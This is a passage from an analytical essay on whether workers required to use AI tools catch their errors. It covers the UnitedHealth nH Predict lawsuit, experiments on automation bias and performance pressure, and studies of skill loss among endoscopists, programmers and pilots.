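The lawsuit adds little independent evidence about the target, because the plaintiffs cite STAT for it. In January 2026 they went further, stating in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) that NaviHealth evaluates coordinators directly on their adherence to nH Predict, and they asked for the records that could prove it. UnitedHealth Group objected that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny coverage. That objection seems weak, because by the company's own account a coordinator can prevent a denial by approving more days.

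Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the request in a 9 March *Order* (2026). Elkins found records about the coordinators "directly relevant" and gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce documents on their evaluation, pay and discipline since November 2017. Elkins also ordered the company to hand over its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, but not the algorithm's source code or data. The order did not settle whether nH Predict determines coverage.

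| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| NaviHealth had a 1% target in 2023 | Reported by STAT from internal documents; admitted by a spokesperson |
| Coordinators who missed it risked discipline or dismissal | Reported by former employees; alleged in the lawsuit; the company says it judged nobody on this measure alone |
| Staff ran nH Predict reports for admission referrals until May 2023 | Admitted in a sworn declaration |
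| nH Predict decided coverage in place of physicians | Alleged; denied by the company; left open in the March order |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a Senate report that the plaintiffs cite. NaviHealth began reviewing these cases in July 2019, but it brought its own staff and rules as well as the nH Predict algorithm, so the rise can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

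Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute. UnitedHealth's plan documents promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" will make the decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that an algorithm made them. The court may eventually have to consider whether a decision still belongs to the clinician if the employer penalises any answer other than the algorithm's. In the latest account, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) wrote in late September that the suit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

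### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, were reportedly under time pressure. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputes this account and says the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care.

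If the report is right, Cigna's doctors lacked epistemic access. They couldn't have found a reason to disagree in 1.2 seconds, so they would have agreed even without a target for agreement. NaviHealth's coordinators were busy too, but they read records and spoke to patients, and several were sure that particular forecasts were wrong. More time per case would have helped Cigna's doctors notice errors, whereas it would have given NaviHealth's coordinators more reasons to override forecasts that they were still under pressure to meet.

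## Experiments on choice, pressure and catching AI errors

Several of NaviHealth's coordinators were sure that particular forecasts were wrong, but nobody knows how many wrong forecasts they let through, because nobody has a list of the wrong ones. In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. To test whether people catch fewer of a tool's errors when they had no say in using it, researchers could give two groups the same faulty tool, require one group to use it, let the other choose whether to, and compare how many errors each group catches.

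No published experiment seems to have both varied how much choice people have about using an AI tool and planted errors for them to catch. Some vary the choice but use a tool that is never wrong, while others plant errors but give everyone the same amount of choice. Judging how choice affects error-catching therefore means combining results from the two kinds, which takes some guesswork.

### Varying how much choice people have

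Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, put 274 people in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. At the end of each, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it didn't recommend, leaving four, two or one available.

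People with a single option saved the drone more often than anyone else and decided faster. They also felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both gaps widened over the ten rounds. Their motivation didn't drop measurably.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because, in the nine rounds that counted, the AI always left the right action available. A participant with one button could fail only by not pressing it in time. These participants could not override the AI, which makes the design an extreme version of compelled agreement. If nobody can override, the catch rate and the false override rate are both zero, and the final error rate is the tool's own. That is ideal with a perfect tool, but if the tool had been wrong one time in ten, the single-option group would have crashed at least one drone in ten.

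Among people with two or more options, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale. Perhaps feeling autonomous makes people more careful, but people who find the task easy might also feel more autonomous.

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. De Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede (2021), in *Design Foundations for AI Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 423 undergraduates a logic puzzle that involved matching four employees to jobs and hours. A chatbot offered everyone the same hints, but some students had to ask for them while others got them automatically. According to Faas and colleagues' summary, people whose support was always on felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose whether to reveal it. Faas and colleagues suspect that autonomy had little to do with the difference in performance, because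 people who have to ask for help use less of it, and so do worse if the help is mostly accurate.

If that explanation is right, the result favours requiring people to look at a good tool's output. But the original evidence is weak. De Vreede and colleagues don't report the two groups' scores side by side. They report that, in a statistical model that also included other variables, students who *felt* more autonomous scored lower, by about a third of an answer out of eight for a typical difference in felt autonomy. The plain correlation between feeling autonomous and being accurate was 0.03, practically zero. None of the hints was wrong, so this experiment doesn't measure how often people catch errors either.

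Newer direct tests of required use are hard to find. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), participants sometimes had to hand a question over to an AI or another person. Several disliked having to do this even when they were confident they knew the answer. Others admitted handing over questions without trying them because working out the answer would have taken time. These comments come from a feedback form, and the paper calls for more research on how mandatory help affects people's confidence and problem-solving.

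There is clearer evidence on what people do when they can refuse an AI tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid to use the tool on more diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

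Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. People reacted to errors in the right direction but much too weakly, and they undervalued the tool most when it was good. But a worker whose protocol sends every case through the tool can't respond to its failures by using it less, so she has to catch the errors one at a time.

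### Making disagreement more work than agreement

Some employers let staff override a tool but require a written justification each time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a large trial of a similar arrangement as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so takes extra effort. That summary is accurate but omits an important part of the results.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in an online labour pool to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Some participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect. Others also had to type in the right value for any figure they marked as incorrect.

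The people with the extra typing objected less often. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so the extra work lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate in the error formula. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People with the extra typing judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the participants.

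They cancelled out for a tool that was wrong on four of the seven figures that counted. With a more accurate tool, as in the caseworker's example, fewer overrides can mean fewer errors, so a little extra work per override might improve the results. This is a fair argument for justification rules, as long as the errors that go uncorrected aren't much worse than the unnecessary changes the rule prevents.

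Detection depended far more on the kind of error than on the typing. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It may have been too small, or the participants may already have been trying. Extra motivation can't do much to help people catch errors they don't know how to recognise.

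Fewer than half of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among them, those who liked AI missed more of its errors than sceptics did. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures.

This complicates the case against compelled use. When use is voluntary, enthusiasts presumably use the tools most and so do most of the checking. A mandate brings in the sceptics, who were the better checkers in this trial. A programmer who loved the assistant before it became compulsory may let more of its errors through than a colleague who resents it. But the sceptics in the trial had chosen to do a short paid task. Months of resentment over being forced to use a tool could make a person stop caring whether the output is right, or even want it to be wrong, like the employee in Huxiu's feature who left the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

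### Time limits, penalties and being held accountable

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared two kinds of pressure. They had 302 online workers judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. For eight reviews, workers earned a 50-cent bonus per correct answer. For another eight, they also lost 80 cents per wrong answer, and for the last eight, they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to get the bonus.

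The 30-second time limit lowered accuracy slightly. Workers took about 20 seconds per review with the limit and about 30 without it. They also relied more on the AI's verdict when timed, and one said they "just went with it" in those cases.

The threat of losing money slowed people down without making them more accurate. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. But when the AI gave no explanation or one written by ChatGPT, the penalty made people somewhat less likely to keep a correct first answer after wrong advice. The penalty made no such difference when the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. This is limited evidence about penalties, because extra care could achieve little on this task. People can hardly tell these reviews apart (their unaided accuracy is about 55%, and guessing would give 50%).

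Evidence on accountability is patchier. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues in which managers under the pressure of responsibility made worse use of AI advice, but the managers only reported how they would behave. In Almog's experiment, freelancers overrode the AI more if they knew that an evaluator could see how often they followed it, and their accuracy fell.

Psychologists who study detection distinguish how readily a person objects from how well they can tell a wrong output from a right one. Objecting more readily raises both the catch rate and the false override rate, while getting better at telling the difference can raise the first and lower the second. Extra typing and a watching evaluator seem mostly to have changed how readily people objected, which an employer can do quite easily with rewards and penalties. People need knowledge and time to get better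 at spotting errors, and of the pressures in these experiments, the time limit was the most consistently harmful.

### Professionals given wrong advice

Online workers checking hotel reviews have little training in the task and little reason to care. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, which laboratories need to know before running certain DNA tests. They judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI system. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and substantially off on the rest. For half of the images, a countdown gave participants 10 seconds.

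The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. In 29, they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after correct advice. By this measure, switching to the AI's side did slightly more harm than good. On average, however, the AI brought estimates closer to the truth. Without the countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

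Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But those under the countdown ended up further from the truth, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Participants also gave the AI's estimate more weight when short of time, and people with more years in the field gave it less.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled people. But people don't give identical estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 38 might have changed their minds without any AI.

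*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who had been taught about AI would still follow its mistakes when they could choose whether to consult it. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, each physician worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, and one group's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group's average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose suggestions contained no errors. These averages differ by 11.6 points, but the newsletter reports a gap of 14, which may be an adjusted estimate. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

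These physicians had training and could reject anything the tool suggested, and no employer made them open it. They still followed many of its mistakes. So the freedom to refuse doesn't by itself make people good at catching errors. No group in the trial was under a mandate, so we don't know whether the physicians would have done worse under one.

### Whether experts resist better than the laboratory suggests

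The strongest objection to applying these experiments to workplaces is that most of them don't test people on their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines why some studies find automation bias and others don't. Of the studies it covers, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them a task outside their work. The remaining two, in which experts did their own kind of task, found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

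Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias reported in the literature comes from people who had no reason to check properly. Unlike doctors, who have patients to consider, crowdworkers earn more by finishing quickly.

A recent trial in cardiology fits this. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. With cardiologists overseeing the system, they identified most of this content, and the combination made fewer errors overall. (The cardiologists were also the ones who reported the 6.5%, so inventions that none of them noticed would be missing from it.)

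But the review is weak support for a general rule. It rests on about seven studies of experts at their own work, and its groups of five, two and three studies add up to ten, not nine. Other evidence shows experts deferring to wrong AI suggestions in the work they trained for. Dratsch and colleagues, whose figures appear in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%.

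Experience clearly helped, and other studies agree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without advice. The same review notes that juniors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs. Medical students seem to have trouble noticing when AI makes them less accurate. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

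Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians resisted wrong AI explanations better than laypeople did, but deferred to them noticeably more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Many workplace tools, like the one that drafts the caseworker's letters, show the answer first.

Experts probably catch more AI errors than the crowdworker studies suggest, but fewer than employers might assume. How well laboratory results apply to experts also depends on what protects them from missing errors. If it is their knowledge, a mandate to use AI leaves that intact, at least at first. But Ziadeh and Knoche suspect it is the motivation to check, which would protect experts only while their job rewards checking. An engineer competing on a leaderboard or a nurse with 15 minutes per call has some of the same reasons to hurry as a crowdworker,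 so the experiments that look least realistic may apply to them better than expected.

### When the tool is better than the person checking it

Another objection is that people's failure to catch errors matters little when a strong tool is right more often than the person checking it, because the more freely people override such a tool, the worse the results. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. It adds that distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The independence that helps experts reject bad advice may therefore also lead them to reject good advice.

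The radiologists' results allow a rough test because they provide both the catch rate (here, the share of mammograms rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion) and the false override rate (the share rated incorrectly despite a right one) for the same people. The other columns apply the error formula, first with the experiment's own AI error rate of 30% (12 wrong suggestions in 40) and then with a better tool's error rate of 10%.

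| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after checking, tool wrong 30% | Errors after checking, tool wrong 10% | Checking helps only if the tool is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 26.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28.7% | 21.4% | 28% |

With the experiment's tool, only the very experienced radiologists improved on the suggestions, and only slightly. With the better tool, even they would raise the error rate from 10% to 21.4%. To improve on that tool's suggestions, they would have to cut the share of correct suggestions they overrode from 17.7% to about 5%, while still catching errors at the same rate.

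The most experienced readers had both the highest catch rate and the lowest false override rate. They were better than their juniors at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more willing to override the AI, and an agreement target could not have taught them that skill.

The table probably makes human checking look worse than it is. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories on the BI-RADS scale, and the calculation counts every such disagreement as a spoiled output, even if the patient's treatment would be the same. People would also probably trust a better tool more and override it less, but the 10% column is calculated as if they would override it just as often. Some errors are also more harmful than others. With the 10% tool, the very experienced radiologists would still do more good than harm if each error they caught was at least 3.5 times as bad as each one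 they introduced. Many patients would probably accept that trade if the caught errors were missed cancers and the introduced ones were unnecessary extra scans.

Still, the objection has force, and it will have more as tools improve. Leaving the easy cases to the tool and having people concentrate on those where it is unsure may not answer it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach with 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions that the AI got right. On the 76 that it got wrong, where human correction was most needed, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

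If a tool really is better than anyone available to check it, though, it makes sense to drop the check or have people examine only a sample. Requiring a person to review every output while discouraging them from changing any takes nearly as much work as a real check. It produces about the same errors as having no check, except that a person is recorded as having approved them.

### Fear of losing the job

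The largest penalty for a wrong answer in any of these experiments was 80 cents. No participant could lose a promotion, and none had to work under the same manager the next day. Beebe risked discipline if she overrode an alert wrongly, and former NaviHealth employees said they could be dismissed for departing from the forecast. Nobody has measured how threats like these affect the share of AI errors that workers catch.

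Requiring workers to use an AI tool could make them more or less likely to correct its errors. A worker who expects to be blamed for the tool's mistakes might read its output more closely than someone who chose to use it. One who expects trouble for being "resistant to AI" might notice an error and say nothing. The experiments mostly record what people decide, so they would count that silence as automation bias even though the worker wasn't fooled. The distinction matters because training helps workers who miss errors, but not those who notice them and are afraid to speak up.

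None of the experiments penalised people simply for overriding the AI, the way an agreement target does. Haduong and Smith deducted money for wrong answers, whatever the AI had recommended. The closest thing to a penalty for overriding was the extra typing in Beck and colleagues' trial, which took people a few seconds.

The experiments were also short, and most of their tools were wrong very often. Participants in the drone study typically finished in 40 minutes, whereas a mandate lasts for months, and one group's sense of autonomy was still falling behind the others' as the rounds went on. Someone who meets an error in every second or third case has good reason to watch for the next one, but a caseworker may approve fifty good letters before seeing a bad one.

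Researchers can't ethically threaten volunteers with dismissal, but they could get closer to the real situation with an employer's help. The employer could relax a penalty for overriding the AI in some branches before others, as happened with MedTech Corp's usage target, and hide a few known errors among harmless test cases in every branch. Researchers could then compare the catch rate and false override rate under each rule. Afterwards, they could ask staff anonymously which planted errors they had noticed, which would separate the people who missed them from the people who kept quiet.

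## Whether relying on AI erodes the skill needed to check it

Most of the experiments on catching AI errors were too short for anyone's skills to change, but a worker who is required to use a tool may use it for years. If her own ability fades over those years, she will catch fewer of the tool's errors, even with plenty of time to check and a manager who welcomes overrides. Skill loss develops more slowly than automation bias, which can mislead a fully skilled person on the first day.

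### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

The adenoma detection rate isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. If a share *g* of patients have an adenoma, and the doctor finds one in a share *h* of those patients, then

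detection rate = *g* × *h*

So the rate can fall because doctors miss more or because fewer of their patients have anything to find.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a separate trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when the tool was off. It left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, while doctors got used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

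Before the tool arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In both periods, doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy.

The detection rate fell by about a fifth in relative terms. If the caseworker's catch rate fell by the same proportion, from 60% to 48%, she would miss 26 of the 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000 instead of 20.

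### What else could explain the fall

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only this one study. But the study compared two periods, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed between them.

The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They couldn't adjust for everything, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

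The workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Total workload probably rose by less, since screening had stopped. But the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that doctors were hurrying.

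On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened. That's possible, but the rates with and without AI would also both have fallen if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

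The fall also varied widely between clinics and doctors. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 points, while the two that started at 22–23% dropped much less. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good months are followed by more ordinary ones. Most of the overall fall came from the five female doctors. Among the 14 men, the fall was only 2.9 points and could easily be chance.

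Three months is a short time in which to judge skill. Budzyń and colleagues say they chose a short period on purpose, because experienced doctors' abilities were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result harder to explain as lost skill. Doctors with decades of experience would have had to lose a fifth of their ability in a few months, and lack of practice can't explain much of that loss, because they were still doing over four-fifths as many unaided colonoscopies as before.

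A change of habit is a more plausible explanation. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the tool's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the lead researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance was probably part of the cause. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues said it was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

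### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't need laboratory confirmation.

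| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect wears off once people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to workers required to use AI, because they will keep using it.

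The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss either. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate from roughly 23% to 31%. They also got no benefit from the tool, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were on average nearly two years into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

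### Programmers learning something new

All the Polish doctors had learned their work long before AI arrived. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people use AI while they are still learning. They gave two tasks to 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Both tasks required Trio. A random half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and the other half had only web search and the instructions. Everyone was told to finish as fast as they could, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

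The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the 35-minute limit may have made the time saved look smaller than it was.

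The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain faults in code. This is bad for oversight because reviewers of AI-written code need that skill. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned it by running into errors and fixing them. People in that group typically hit three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

People used the assistant in very different ways, which the average does not show. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups.

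| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
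| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as people with no AI. But they chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may learn more anyway. Each group had only two to seven people, so the exact scores are unreliable.

Larger trials show a similar split. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes Contractor and Reyes's supervised trial of 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants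 chose how to use the AI in these trials too, but the pattern is consistent enough to take seriously.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The quiz tested skills that people need to check an AI's work, but it didn't ask them to review any, so it didn't measure how many errors they would catch.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, and a short refresher may be enough. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), advice from an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites research in which pilots recovered up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice.

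A refresher can't help someone who never learned the skill. The programmers who had the AI write everything would need to work through the tasks themselves, make mistakes and find out why the code failed. Employers have to give new staff time for this and accept that they will be slower than colleagues who use the tool. It also helps if new staff learn the basics before they use the tool for every task. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommended regular sessions without AI for trainee endoscopists, who might otherwise wait for the tool's markings and never learn to search on their own.

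Employers could easily miss the second problem, because no individual checker gets worse. Suppose an office has 100 checkers who each catch 60% of a tool's errors. Five per cent leave every year, and their replacements, who learned the job with the tool, catch only 30%. After ten years, about 40 of the 100 are replacements, and the office catches 48% of errors. Testing the same people before and after the tool arrived, as in Poland, would find no decline. To detect the drop, the office would have to test newcomers against a fixed standard, such as experienced staff's catch rate when the tool arrived.

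### Whether having a choice protects skill

A worker who can decline the tool can practise working without it whenever she likes. The caseworker could write every tenth letter from the file to maintain her skill. If she has to start from the AI's draft every time, she depends on her employer for practice.

Neither study tested whether being able to refuse AI matters. The Polish doctors had no say in whether the tool was on, and the study had no comparison group that did. Shen and Tamkin prompted one group to use AI and withheld it from the other. To test the effect of choice, they would have needed a third group that could choose whether to use the assistant.

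Still, the programmers' results suggest that some mandates do more damage than others. Under a monthly query target, a question about a concept counts the same as a request for finished code, so a junior engineer can meet the target and still learn. The Shenzhen department's rule that AI must generate over 80% of the code leaves less room for learning. An engineer there could have the AI write a function and then ask it questions until she understood the code, as the two highest scorers did, but this takes time that engineers may not feel they have when their companies rank them by AI use.

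The freedom to practise also doesn't mean that people will. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25–35% of people told not to use AI used it anyway. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots whether they ever practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer's course as a reference. None did, although all had trained in it. So practice time set aside by the employer may protect skills more than a right to decline the tool. But a usage target discourages even people who want to practise, since every letter the caseworker writes by hand lowers her count.

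### Which skills a checker can give up

People have always stopped practising skills that machines made unnecessary. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the clinics saw "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor whose tool reliably spots growths can spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. This becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing, faulty or misleading.

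This is a sensible position in general, but the Polish results don't offer much support for it. If doctors had put the spared effort to good use, they should have found more adenomas with AI than they used to find without it, and they didn't. (They may have made better decisions about the growths they found, which the detection rate wouldn't show.)

The comparison with calculators also depends on how often the tool is wrong. A calculator is so reliable that hardly anyone needs to check its arithmetic. AI tools do make mistakes, so the person checking one can safely lose only the skills she doesn't need for finding them. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers can forget the exact syntax of a command but must still be able to read code, debug it and understand the ideas behind it. Similarly, the caseworker could become a less polished writer, but she has to know who qualifies for a benefit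 and where in the file to look for the proof. If the office also expects her to take over when the system is down, she needs to be able to write the letters too.

The skills a checker needs may fade fastest. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and steer by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised, but they were much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. With the flight computer off, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant navigation error.

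The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and made the altimeter in front of the pilot give false readings. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they can't show that automation caused these problems. They did find that pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This suggests that pilots might keep their skills partly by closely following what the automation does, as a good checker does. But Casner and colleagues doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

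### Required practice in aviation

Asiana Airlines had a policy of using automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. In 2013 one of its planes crashed while landing at San Francisco in clear weather. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the pilot flying the plane was experienced but "lacked critical flying skills". It recommended that the airline change its policy so that pilots fly manually more often, in training and on normal flights.

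US regulators require some manual flying practice and recommend more. The rule on simulator training, eCFR's *Pilots*, requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand at least every 24 months, including flying slowly and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights, FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to permit and encourage manual flying and let the captain decide when it is safe. European advice from EASA (2013), also voluntary, recommends balancing automation with manual practice.

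There is decent evidence that pilots need to practice flying by hand. The FAA's earlier alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, reported an increase in manual handling errors, based on an analysis of flight data. RASG-PA describes a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a simulated approach by hand. Pilots of smaller aircraft, who take off and land more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots. Once pilots had a few thousand hours, recent practice seemed to matter more than total hours.

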